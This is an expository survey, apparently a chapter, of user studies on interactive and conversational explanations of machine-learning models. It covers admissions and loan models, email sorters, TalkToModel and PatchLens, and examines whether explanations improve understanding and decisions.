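*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* warns that people who can freely manipulate explanations may learn enough about a model to game it or copy it, which gives the lender a reason to hesitate. With the original lender's model and a visible score, someone could work out every number in the applicant's table by changing each feature once. Hiding the score would make copying harder but leave honest applicants with the misleading answers about debt.

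### An admissions model with some of the names hidden

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people learn more about a model by exploring it. The model used a weighted sum of 15 features, such as test scores and grades, to sort applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. The researchers trained it on 100 invented student profiles that two of them had graded by hand.

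The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk in August 2018 and analysed the answers of 199, most of whom said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. Four groups each got a different interface. Two interfaces were interactive, so people could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. The other two were static and only let people browse a fixed set of profiles. One interface of each kind also showed the model's workings in a bar chart of how the weighted features added up and where the boundaries between decisions lay. A control group saw only a list of the features.

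Everyone then answered 12 questions, each with a right answer. In five, people predicted the model's decision about an applicant, or which of three applicants had the best chance. In four, they chose which of several changes would help an applicant most.

The other three questions were about features whose names the researchers had removed so that existing beliefs about admissions would not help. One asked what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70, which people could know only if they had seen what the attribute did. Existing beliefs could still help with the remaining nine questions.

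These are the group averages, worked out from the paper's statistical model:

| What people saw | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-reported understanding (of 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of features only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static, workings shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

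Cheng and colleagues report that interactivity added 2.06 correct answers and 4.75 minutes, while showing the workings added 1.09 correct answers. These figures match the group averages only if the control group is included in the static group with hidden workings. Comparing the four interfaces directly still shows that interactivity helped more, but both effects are somewhat smaller. Interactivity added about 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers and a little over four minutes, and showing the workings added 0.6 to 0.8 correct answers.

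In the paper's table, people who used the static interface with hidden workings gave 0.55 more correct answers than the control group, with a standard error of 0.45, which is not statistically significant. This contradicts the paper's text, which states that all four interfaces beat the control group. So there is no good evidence that browsing past decisions alone taught people anything about the model.

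People who explored also rated their understanding of the model higher, by about half a point out of seven. Those who saw the workings did not, although they answered more questions correctly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar chart made people less sure of themselves by revealing how complicated the model was. People with more technical experience reported understanding the model better but did not score better, while people with a university degree answered about one more question correctly. Neither experience nor education changed how much the interfaces helped.

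None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the model, and participants' comments suggest why. One thought the model was reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others wanted to argue their case to a person, or thought a program would overlook exceptions. Knowing how the weights add up doesn't answer these objections. The unnamed features may also have lowered trust, since some people disliked the idea of mystery variables deciding an application, but every group saw those features.

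The gain in understanding is hard to interpret. People who explored spent about twice as long as the control group, and some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. The paper also describes people as using the interfaces to answer the questions. If they could still use the controls at that point, someone asked about an applicant could have entered the details and read off the decision without having learned any rule. Being able to do that is useful, but it isn't the same as having a good mental model. Even the best group got fewer than eight of the 12 questions right.

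### Correcting an email sorter

Exploring a model doesn't change it. Kulesza and colleagues also wanted people to be able to correct the model, so they built EluciDebug, an experimental email sorter that let people do both in the same display. It looked like an ordinary email program with a folder for each topic, and it predicted which folder each new message belonged in.

EluciDebug used a method called naive Bayes, which is simple enough to explain in full. For a message that might be about hockey or baseball, it calculates:

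odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (*h*₁ ÷ *b*₁) × (*h*₂ ÷ *b*₂) × ...

The first bracket compares the number of messages in the two folders. Each later bracket stands for one word in the message, where *h* is how common that word is in hockey messages and *b* is how common it is in baseball messages. If "stanley" makes up 2 percent of the words in hockey messages and 0.5 percent in baseball messages, it multiplies the odds that the message is about hockey by four. If the folders hold equal numbers of messages and no other word is informative, the chance that the message is about hockey is four in five. If the hockey folder instead holds twice as many messages as the baseball folder, the odds double to eight to one.

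Users could see both parts of this calculation. A word cloud showed which words had counted towards each topic, with larger type for stronger evidence, and a bar chart compared the sizes of the folders. Another chart listed every word the sorter used, each with one bar for hockey and one for baseball. Users could add words, remove them, or drag a bar up or down. Dragging the hockey bar for "stanley" from 2 percent to 4 percent would double how much the word counted towards hockey. After a change, small arrows marked every prediction that had become more or less certain, and an undo button could reverse any change.

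The researchers gave 40 people this version. Another 37 got a version with no explanations, which they could correct only by filing messages in the right folder. All 77 had little or no programming experience. The sorter started with five messages on each sport, and everyone had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible using a pool of 1,185 unsorted messages.

Afterwards, the participants read three short messages about swimming and tennis, the only ones a new sorter had supposedly learned from. They had to say where that sorter would put 12 more messages, and why. The researchers ignored the predictions, which people might have guessed, and graded only the reasons:

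| What the reason depended on | Maximum | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with an obvious link to the topic | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Words with no obvious link | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Folder sizes | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People who had worked with the explanations scored 52 percent higher overall, and almost three-quarters of that gain came from words with no obvious link to the topic. Anyone can guess that "hockey" points to hockey, but a sorter trained on very few messages will also rely on words that only happened to appear in them, which people can't guess by intuition. The test favored this group, though, because they had a sheet showing the important words for the new sorter, like the chart they had used in the program, and the other group did not. Their higher score therefore partly reflects their ability to read such a chart, not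 only what they had learned about how the sorter worked.

Most people in both groups got none of the questions about folder size right, even though it was on screen for every prediction, with its own heading and bar chart. Users had a reason to look at the words because they could change them directly, but they could affect folder sizes only by filing messages. This may be why they ignored the folder sizes, although the researchers didn't test that.

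The explanations also led to a better sorter, at least in the form that people used. Kulesza and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of messages assigned to a topic that belonged there with the share of that topic's messages that the sorter found. The group with explanations averaged 0.85 out of a possible 1, and the other group averaged 0.77. The group with explanations also did less work, filing 47 messages on average instead of 182, and each of their actions improved the score about twice as much.

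The result reversed in a later analysis, when Kulesza and colleagues retrained everyone's sorter on all the words in the messages each person had filed. The group without explanations now scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. To keep the explanations readable, EluciDebug had started with only the ten most informative words, and people with explanations typically ended up with around 36. The group without explanations had filed almost four times as many messages, and those extra examples helped more when every word was available. This analysis ignored all the changes the other group had made to individual words.

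The short, correctable list of words had a drawback, since the group with explanations did slightly better in the all-words analysis, which ignored their edits, than with the lists they had edited by hand. The editing tools may also have distracted people from filing messages, which was duller but effective, since three of them didn't file any. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that editing words is most useful when there are few examples to learn from, and that combining it with filing messages may be best when filing is quick.

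The researchers measured workload with a standard questionnaire and found no evidence of a difference between the groups. The extra information evidently didn't make the task feel much harder, perhaps because filing for half an hour without it was tedious. One participant in the group without explanations said, "That was a long 30 minutes," and several others in that group asked for the information the other group had. Everyone worked for the same 30 minutes, so extra time can't explain the difference in understanding, though it might in the admissions study.

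We can't tell from the EluciDebug study whether people learned from reading the explanations or from making corrections, because the same group did both. The conditions were also favourable, because users knew hockey from baseball, could tell at once when the sorter was wrong, and made changes that affected nobody else. A loan applicant, by contrast, doesn't know who will repay, and no lender would let applicants edit the model that scores them. Few researchers seem to have followed this line of work. *From explainable to interactive AI* (2024), a review of research on how people interact with AI, finds that most studies focus on explaining systems or letting people contest decisions, and that they often overlook letting people adapt the system itself.

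### When exploring feels useful but doesn't help

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviews 48 studies that tested interactive explanations on people. It describes three main kinds of interaction. Roughly, selective explanations let people choose what to see, mutable ones let them change something to see what happens, and dialogic ones let them hold a conversation.

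Bertrand and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found that interactive explanations made people rate a system as more useful and improved the joint performance of people and AI, but took longer to use. Results were mixed for cognitive load and overconfidence. They also note that researchers have rarely measured learning, so much is still unknown about whether exploring a model teaches people how it works.

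Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) reported less encouraging results in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They gave people an AI's help with three tasks: predicting whether a criminal defendant would break the terms of their pretrial release, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and guessing a person's profession from a short biography. Each task had 1,296 participants, who judged 20 cases each.

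The static explanation coloured the features that had pushed the AI towards its prediction. The interactive version added a console that let people edit the input and see whether the prediction changed. They could move a slider for a defendant's age or choose a different offence from a menu, and they could delete any word from a biography. Some participants used the console only in a short training phase, and others had it throughout.

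Compared with static explanations, the console did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate on any of the three tasks or reduce over-reliance. But people judging defendants were more likely to call the AI's help useful when they had the console. Participants in the interactive groups took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the rest.

These results don't contradict the admissions study, because Liu and colleagues measured people's decisions, not whether they could predict the AI. On the two tasks about defendants, the AI was right in only 55 to 68 percent of cases, so people had little to gain from agreeing with it more often.

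Liu and colleagues also asked participants in the two defendant tasks which three features had most influenced their own predictions. In the release task, those who had used the console were more likely to name age and the type of offence, and less likely to name earlier convictions, which were among the features most closely related to what defendants did. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to name race and sex. Race was somewhat informative in those records, so paying attention to it wasn't simply a mistake, but the researchers worry that interactive explanations may reinforce people's biases.

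This may happen because a console shows people only the effects of the changes they choose to make. Someone who already suspects that young defendants are a risk will probably try the age slider first and remember what it does. A fixed list of features, sorted by importance, would at least have shown them other features. The study didn't record enough about which changes people made to confirm this explanation.

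Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues watched 15 people use an early version while thinking aloud. Some hardly touched the console unless prompted, while others played with it so much that the sessions ran long. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do," and asked for examples. Another used the console in the first few cases to find out where the AI's decision changed, then stopped because they felt they had learned enough. That may well be the best way to use such a tool, although a researcher counting clicks would have mistaken it for a loss of interest. The researchers responded to the confusion by adding a video and an on-screen reminder to use the console.

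### Exploring a language model

An applicant can learn the lender's model by trying eight controls. A language model accepts any text, so its users have far more to change and much less guidance about which changes would be informative. Someone who changes a word in a question and gets a different answer can't easily tell whether the effect is general or specific to that question.

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, tested interactive articles about AI on 605 people. Each person studied one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity, or how datasets reflect their makers' choices. The article on language models let readers blank out a word in a sentence, see which words the model would fill in, and watch the list change as they rewrote the rest. One group used the interactive article, another read a PDF with the same text, and a third got no tutorial.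 Before and after, everyone answered questions about realistic situations, such as a company using AI to screen job applications.

The interactive group's scores improved on three of the topics but fell on language models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp because they work with probabilities, and that learners may need guided examples. But scores on this topic also fell in the PDF group and in the group that had studied nothing, so exploring can't have caused the drop. The second set of questions may have been harder.

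In the more informative comparison, which covers all topics and adjusts for people's earlier scores, the interactive group did not do meaningfully better than the PDF group, and its lead over people with no tutorial was not statistically significant. On topics they hadn't studied, the interactive group beat people with no tutorial but did not clearly beat the PDF readers. People who clicked and scrolled more didn't consistently learn more. The paper's abstract describes interactive simulations as effective, and scores did improve after the tutorial, but a plain document seems to have worked about as well. The questions also tested whether people could spot problems with AI in general, which is a different skill from predicting what a particular model will do.

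*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting people with no background in AI experiment with a language model's internal workings. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for each piece of text. Normally only the final layer's numbers are converted into a predicted word. PatchLens converts the numbers at every layer into the words they come closest to and shows these words in a grid, so people can see how a prediction forms.

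Users can also interfere with the model's computation. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". The user finds the cell for "Tower" at layer 20, where the closest word is "France" and "Paris" comes third, and drags it onto the last part of "Colosseum" at the same layer. The model then completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris". This is like our applicant copying their brother's points for missed payments into their own calculation and seeing the score go from 30 to 44. The experiment shows that the model was using the information in that cell, at least for this pair of sentences.

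Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive tool that shows the parts of a small language model. They randomly assigned people to use one or the other for about an hour and analysed the results of 61. On a 13-question test about how language models produce text, PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers for PatchLens users to 0.34 more, so the result is inconclusive, though it rules out any large advantage for PatchLens. The gap narrows to 0.91 if one question is left out because it used a technical term that PatchLens never taught.

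PatchLens users nevertheless rated their own understanding slightly higher than the other group did. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy on six of the nine things the test covered, compared with one for the other group. This is only a descriptive pattern in a small study, but it resembles the overconfidence found in some of the studies that Bertrand and colleagues reviewed.

The tools differed more clearly in mental demand and in how willing people were to try their own ideas. PatchLens users reported a median mental demand of 7 out of 10, compared with 8 for Transformer Explainer users. Both tools accept any text, but 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users.

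Users mostly wrote variations on the tutorial's examples. One example, "Earlier I told you my favorite color", showed that the model has no information beyond the text it is given, and users tried the same thing with pets and with their mother's name. After another example showed the model continuing a pattern of false sums, one person told it that cats are made up of small mice and asked what dogs are made up of. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people explore when a tool has shown them what kind of question to ask, and that being allowed to explore isn't enough. Their tutorial had 18 prompts and encouraged people to add more, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a single sentence.

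This fits earlier research that they cite. A 1998 review by Ton de Jong and Wouter van Joolingen found that people learn less from simulations when they explore without guidance. A 2023 study by J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira and others found that non-experts tended to generalise from a single language model response instead of varying their inputs systematically. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held before building PatchLens, philosophy students found interesting patterns in a language model but couldn't tell how far those patterns held. One student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

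Neither group in the PatchLens study had a static explanation, so the study can't show whether exploring a model helps people more than reading an explanation. It does suggest an easy improvement to the lender's page, which could open with a worked example that changes two features at once, such as missed payments and recent applications, and then invite applicants to try another pair. Many applicants would never think to change two features together, and that is the experiment that would show this applicant how to get the loan.

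## Does a conversation explain a model better than a fixed display?

A page of sliders mostly helps loan applicants who think of the right settings to change. In a conversation, an applicant could ask, "Can I get the loan without paying off any debt?" *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) argues that researchers should pay more attention to conversational explanations, because conversation is becoming the main way many people use AI systems.

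An ordinary chatbot couldn't answer that question properly because it couldn't run the lender's model. If the applicant pasted in the lender's letter, the chatbot could explain the terms, but it would have to guess at anything the letter left out. A *conversational explainer* is connected to the model and can run it. Researchers often compare it with a *dashboard*, a fixed screen that shows several explanations of a model side by side or under separate tabs.

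### From a question to an answer

TalkToModel, the best-known conversational explainer, is designed for models that sort cases into categories using a table of features. Slack, Krishna and colleagues described it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022) and published the final version of the paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2023.

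Suppose our applicant asks such a system, "Would I get the loan if I had no missed payments?" It would answer in three steps.

A language model first translates the question into a command built from a fixed list of operations. This command would pick out the applicant's record, set missed payments to zero and request the model's prediction. Other operations rank features, search for counterfactuals or look for patterns in the model's mistakes. Two operations look up what the user last asked about, so a follow-up like "What about my savings?" still concerns the same applicant.

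Second, the system runs the command on the model. Here the score comes out at 44, which is still a refusal. A question about *why* the lender refused is harder, because different attribution methods can give different answers. TalkToModel runs LIME with four settings and SHAP with one, then keeps the explanation that does best on a test. The test makes small random changes to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output moves:

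movement(*k*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with random changes to the top *k* features)|

Here *f* is the model and *x* is the applicant's data. TalkToModel makes small changes to the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half the features (four for the lender), and adds up how much the score moves each time. An explanation that ranked housing first would do badly if small changes to housing hardly affected the score.

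Third, the system puts the result into a prewritten sentence. In one diabetes example, a user asks what would happen to patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10. The answer is that the share predicted to have diabetes would rise from 53.2 to 69.9 percent.

Errors can enter at every step, including the translation of questions into commands. Slack and colleagues tested this translation on questions they had written and that paid workers had then reworded. The best language model they tried produced exactly the right command for 63.5 percent of questions about credit, 66.4 percent about reoffending and 76.8 percent about diabetes. For questions that combined operations in ways the training examples didn't, the figures were between 24 and 51 percent. This is a strict measure, since a slightly different command may still lead to the right answer. But TalkToModel produces only commands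 it can run, so if it mistranslates a question, the user may get a clear and accurate answer to a different one.

Newer language models are better at this but still make mistakes. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, tested six of them on 343 requests about a model that predicts heart disease. The best one chose the right functions and details, or correctly ran nothing, in 90 percent of cases, and the worst in 72 percent. When the user didn't specify a patient, two models sometimes used patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so.

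In the second step, the best of five explanations may still be poor. TalkToModel's test also measures something slightly different from what the applicant wants to know. If the lender took off the same 14 points for any number of missed payments, a small change from five to six would not affect the score, and the test would undervalue an explanation that correctly ranked missed payments second.

Prewritten sentences prevent a language model from inventing numbers in the third step, but their wording can still mislead. In the diabetes example, the prewritten sentence described body mass index as "highly important", although its average rank was 2.86 among eight features. Barbu and colleagues also used prewritten text, and never sent the results to the language model. This also kept patients' data from the company that ran the model.

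### Looking up answers

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular open-source dashboard in a study of 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Participants could also choose "could not determine".

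| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that healthcare workers answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Share of those answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Questions that professionals answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Share of those answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question, everyone | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

If unanswered questions count as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79 percent right with TalkToModel and 49 percent with the dashboard. Much of the difference came from their trouble navigating the dashboard. Nearly half of their mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about which features mattered most for one patient. They could just ask TalkToModel these questions, but on the dashboard they had to open the right tab, select the patient and sort the features.

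Both tools stayed open while people answered, so the study shows how well they could look things up but not what they learned about the model. Speed mattered less to some of the professionals. All 13 answered every question correctly with TalkToModel, but only seven said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard in future. One said they would "almost always rather look at the data" themselves.

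### Learning from follow-up questions

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested what people can do after the conversation ends. They showed 120 people how three image classifiers had labelled the same five pictures. The labels were identical, but each came with an explanation showing which parts of the picture had influenced it. Some people saw explanations from LIME, and others saw heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM. The participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures.

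Half of them then discussed a further example in an online chat, and the other half spent 15 minutes reading about it by themselves. Everyone then took the same test again. These are the shares of correct choices, where guessing would get about 33 percent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% |

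Self-reported understanding also rose by more than a point out of seven after a conversation, and by much less after reading.

However, the participants thought they were talking to a chatbot when a human expert was typing the answers. The study therefore shows what a very good explainer might achieve. Many of the questions were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or how the explanation method worked. A page that answered the most common ones might have closed some of the gap.

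People could also do well on the test by trusting explanations that looked sensible. Zhang and colleagues chose pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations, so that people who understood the explanations could find the right answer. With other pictures, the same reasoning could lead people to the wrong classifier.

In a follow-up, *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the expert with EMCEE, a language model that can also process pictures, and trained it on conversations it had generated itself. In a study of 60 people, those who talked to EMCEE gained more than those who talked to the model it was based on or who only read. But EMCEE writes its own answers, so they can be false. The researchers used a second program to remove false statements from the training conversations, but that program judged only 79.5 percent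 of its test sentences correctly.

A conversation may also help because it lets people take in explanations one at a time. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, tested this with a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first judged ten people by intuition. They then studied explanations of ten more cases, with a practice question after each, and finally predicted what the model would decide about the original ten. One group got all the explanations of a case together in a report, while the other chose questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window.

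The two groups performed about equally well at the start, but the chat group did better at the end. Judging by the test statistic, a random member of the chat group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65 percent of the time. Self-reported understanding didn't differ significantly between the groups, so people who had learned more didn't seem to realise it.

Participants in this study didn't type any questions, so the benefit can't have come from asking in their own words. Choosing what to look at next may have been enough to produce it. The participants who ended up understanding the model best usually asked which features mattered most, then what would happen if one of them changed. They used these what-if questions especially often, yet rated them the least useful. People who asked more about individual features also tended to understand the model better, though this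 may be because keen participants both asked more and learned more.

Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded, among others, anyone who justified a final answer with "work-life balance", an irrelevant feature planted to catch inattentive participants. This may also have removed some attentive people who had misunderstood the explanations.

### Deciding about loans

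Results are less encouraging when people make decisions with the model's help. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's advice and made a final decision. The advice was right for seven of the ten applicants.

One group saw only the advice. The others could also consult five kinds of explanation, either on a dashboard or in one of three chats. In the basic chat, people clicked on ready-made questions. The second also prompted them to check the features they themselves had relied on. In the third, they could type anything to a chatbot based on GPT-4.

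| What people had | Average minutes | Correct final decisions | Switched to the AI's answer when only it was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Basic chat | 52 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat with prompts | 45 | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 62 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The paper's detailed results don't really support its abstract, which says that the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. People who used the dashboard or either of the two chats with ready-made questions found the AI system more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its advice, but self-reported understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and those chats.

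The GPT-4 group scored significantly lower on the study's objective measure of understanding than the other groups that received explanations. The measure compared the three features that people said had influenced their own decision with those that SHAP ranked highest for the AI. The measure is questionable, because someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score.

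The evidence of over-reliance is clearer. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its advice kept a correct answer 57 percent of the time. That fell to 29 percent with the dashboard and to 11 percent with the GPT-4 chat, significantly lower than with the dashboard. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, and that fluent answers made it worse. The percentages are rough because each person received only three wrong pieces of advice.

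The chats also took longer, partly because people had to view at least two explanations for each applicant. The GPT-4 group spent almost three times as long as the group that saw only the advice. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and on average every group did worse than the AI would have alone.

### Predicting bike rentals

A conversation might be more useful when a model has faults that people can recognise. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals but deliberately gave it too little data. It learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. The researchers told the 42 participants that the model was imperfect and showed everyone charts of how each feature affected its predictions. For help with the charts, some had a chatbot that could query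 the model, and the others had a fixed set of written questions and answers.

Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and saw the true number of rentals after each one. They then made predictions for new cases without either kind of help, and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

| | Chatbot | Written answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
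| Average error in predicting rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (the model) |
| Correct answers about how the model worked | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Correct answers about where it went wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Across both groups, the participants' average error was 99.3, clearly lower than the model's. None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Because every participant received an explanation, the study can't show whether either kind helped. Participants may have learned from the feedback, or already known that fewer people cycle in strong wind.

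Kruschel and colleagues call these results preliminary. They report that participants spent an average of 74 minutes on the study but made only modest use of the help. This probably limited how much a chatbot could benefit them. The researchers doubt that a larger sample would change the result, but 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. They plan a full study that will include a group without help.

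### Correcting a misunderstanding

In October 2026, Barbu and colleagues reported a small healthcare study comparing a chat with a dashboard. Both tools used the same heart disease model and the same explanation methods. Ten people with healthcare backgrounds took part, but the researchers rejected five sets of answers that showed signs of AI help or other cheating. The remaining five participants tried both tools.

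The chat was better at keeping people's attention on one patient. When the researchers asked which feature had contributed most to a patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly using the chat. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most to the model *overall*, confusing a global explanation with a local one. The dashboard showed both kinds in neighbouring panels, and two of the five noted that they weren't sure which the question meant.

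The chat caused a different confusion. When asked to describe the model that made the heart disease predictions, one person named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat. The predictions came from a small decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake may judge the predictions by how well the chatbot writes. Participants generally found the chat easier and clearer, but typically trusted the two tools equally. All three participants interviewed wanted the two combined.

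Five people are too few to show which tool is better, but their mistakes suggest that people can draw wrong conclusions from correct explanations. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), published in September, examined how this happens through interviews with nine people without training in machine learning. The interviews were about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied.

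For each explanation, the researchers asked people which features had mattered most, whether a certain feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what would raise the score to 50. No explanation gave enough information to answer all four questions. People rarely said so, and instead made assumptions to work out an answer.

For example, seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Someone who assumed the same about our lender would conclude that missed payments and recent applications were the main reasons for the refusal, because clearing them would be enough to reverse it. In fact, debt lost the applicant more points than both combined.

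Four people made a different mistake with the feature attribution. One reasoned that some features had counted against the applicant, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". But a negative number doesn't show whether raising or lowering the value would help. Under the American scoring system that gave most points to people who had just moved or had stayed put for years, someone in between could have gained points with either a shorter or a longer stay.

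Xuan and colleagues next showed people all three explanations on a dashboard, then let them question an ordinary conversational explainer. Together, these provided the information people had been missing, but many kept their original interpretation. One person read a feature attribution and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. Answering people's questions did not reliably correct them, because nobody had told them that the first explanation couldn't support their conclusion.

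Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that compares each question with a description of what the explanation on the screen can and can't show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and then provides one that can.

They tested it online with 316 people. Some got only an explanation with a short note on what it showed. Others could also question a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, or the full Navigator, which supplied a suitable explanation as well. The researchers then took the chatbots away and asked ten questions about two new applicants. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". This is how often people recognised that:

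| | Feature attribution | What-if curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had used the Navigator also did better than the explanation-only group on the four questions that the explanation could answer, so they weren't just choosing "cannot tell" every time. However, they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the explanation-only group, which may account for some of the improvement. The online study had no group with an ordinary conversational explainer, so the evidence that answering a question isn't enough comes from the nine interviews. Even with the Navigator, people missed more than a third of the questions that the explanation couldn't answer.

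## Do the explanations people like lead to better decisions?

Suppose the lender's model only gives advice, and a loan officer makes the final decision. The officer may like the table of points, find it clear, and understand the model well enough to predict that our applicant would score 44 without the missed payments. But the officer has to judge whether the applicant will repay, and the model can be wrong about that even if the officer understands it well.

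Someone can therefore like an explanation without understanding the model, or understand the model and still decide badly. Conversely, an officer who has no idea how the model works will make fairly good decisions by copying it, provided it is more accurate than they are.

Understanding the model helps more directly with the applicant's decisions. Someone deciding what to change before applying again needs to predict what the model will do, whether or not its assessment of them is correct.

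### Why people think they understand

The illusion of explanatory depth got its name from a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how each device worked. The illusion was much weaker for simple facts, such as the names of capital cities. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake being able to see the parts of a device for knowing how they work together.

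In 2021, Michael Chromik and others tested whether explanations of a learned model produce the same illusion. They gave SHAP explanations of single outputs, laid out like a spreadsheet, to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 people online, none of whom had technical training. The participants had to work out how the model behaved in general from these single cases. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

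A table of points also has visible parts. The applicant can see all eight features and what each contributed, and may feel they know how the lender scores people in general.

Simplicity, intuitiveness and interactivity could each make this worse. When a letter gives only two reasons, people may think they understand the model because the letter is easy to read, and they have few chances to get stuck. They also have little cause to look further when the reasons are familiar. Bauer and colleagues found that the beliefs people picked up from explanations also affected their decisions in related areas, so an applicant might carry a misconception about one lender's model to the next lender. Controls can give people a sense of mastery because a slider responds to every movement, even if they have tried only the settings they already suspected mattered. PatchLens users, for example, were overconfident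 on most of what their test covered.

Most of this is inferred from separate findings, because few experiments have varied one of the three criteria and measured liking, understanding and decisions together.

### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

One pair of experiments, reported by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, came close. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right three-quarters of the time. The two types of explanation were a list of the main ingredients it had recognised and four photographs of meals it had identified as similar.

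In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a task researchers often use in place of a real decision. In the second, 65 other people made their own decisions about the meals. They saw the AI's recommendations with one kind of explanation in the first half of the session and the other kind in the second half.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
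| People who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding about the meal** | | |
| People who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made their own decisions mostly preferred the ingredient list, and they trusted it more and found it more helpful. But they caught the AI's mistakes less often with it. The preference was only just statistically significant, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

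The results of the prediction task did not suggest this. People predicted the AI equally well with either explanation, and they preferred the one that people making decisions liked less. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people have to study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but can ignore them when making a decision. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the same decisions. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction experiment had, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention.

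The earlier experiments with alien recipes and the admissions model both tested whether people could work out what a system would do. Their results are useful to a lender writing a letter to an applicant, but they may not show which display would help a loan officer notice that the model has made a mistake.

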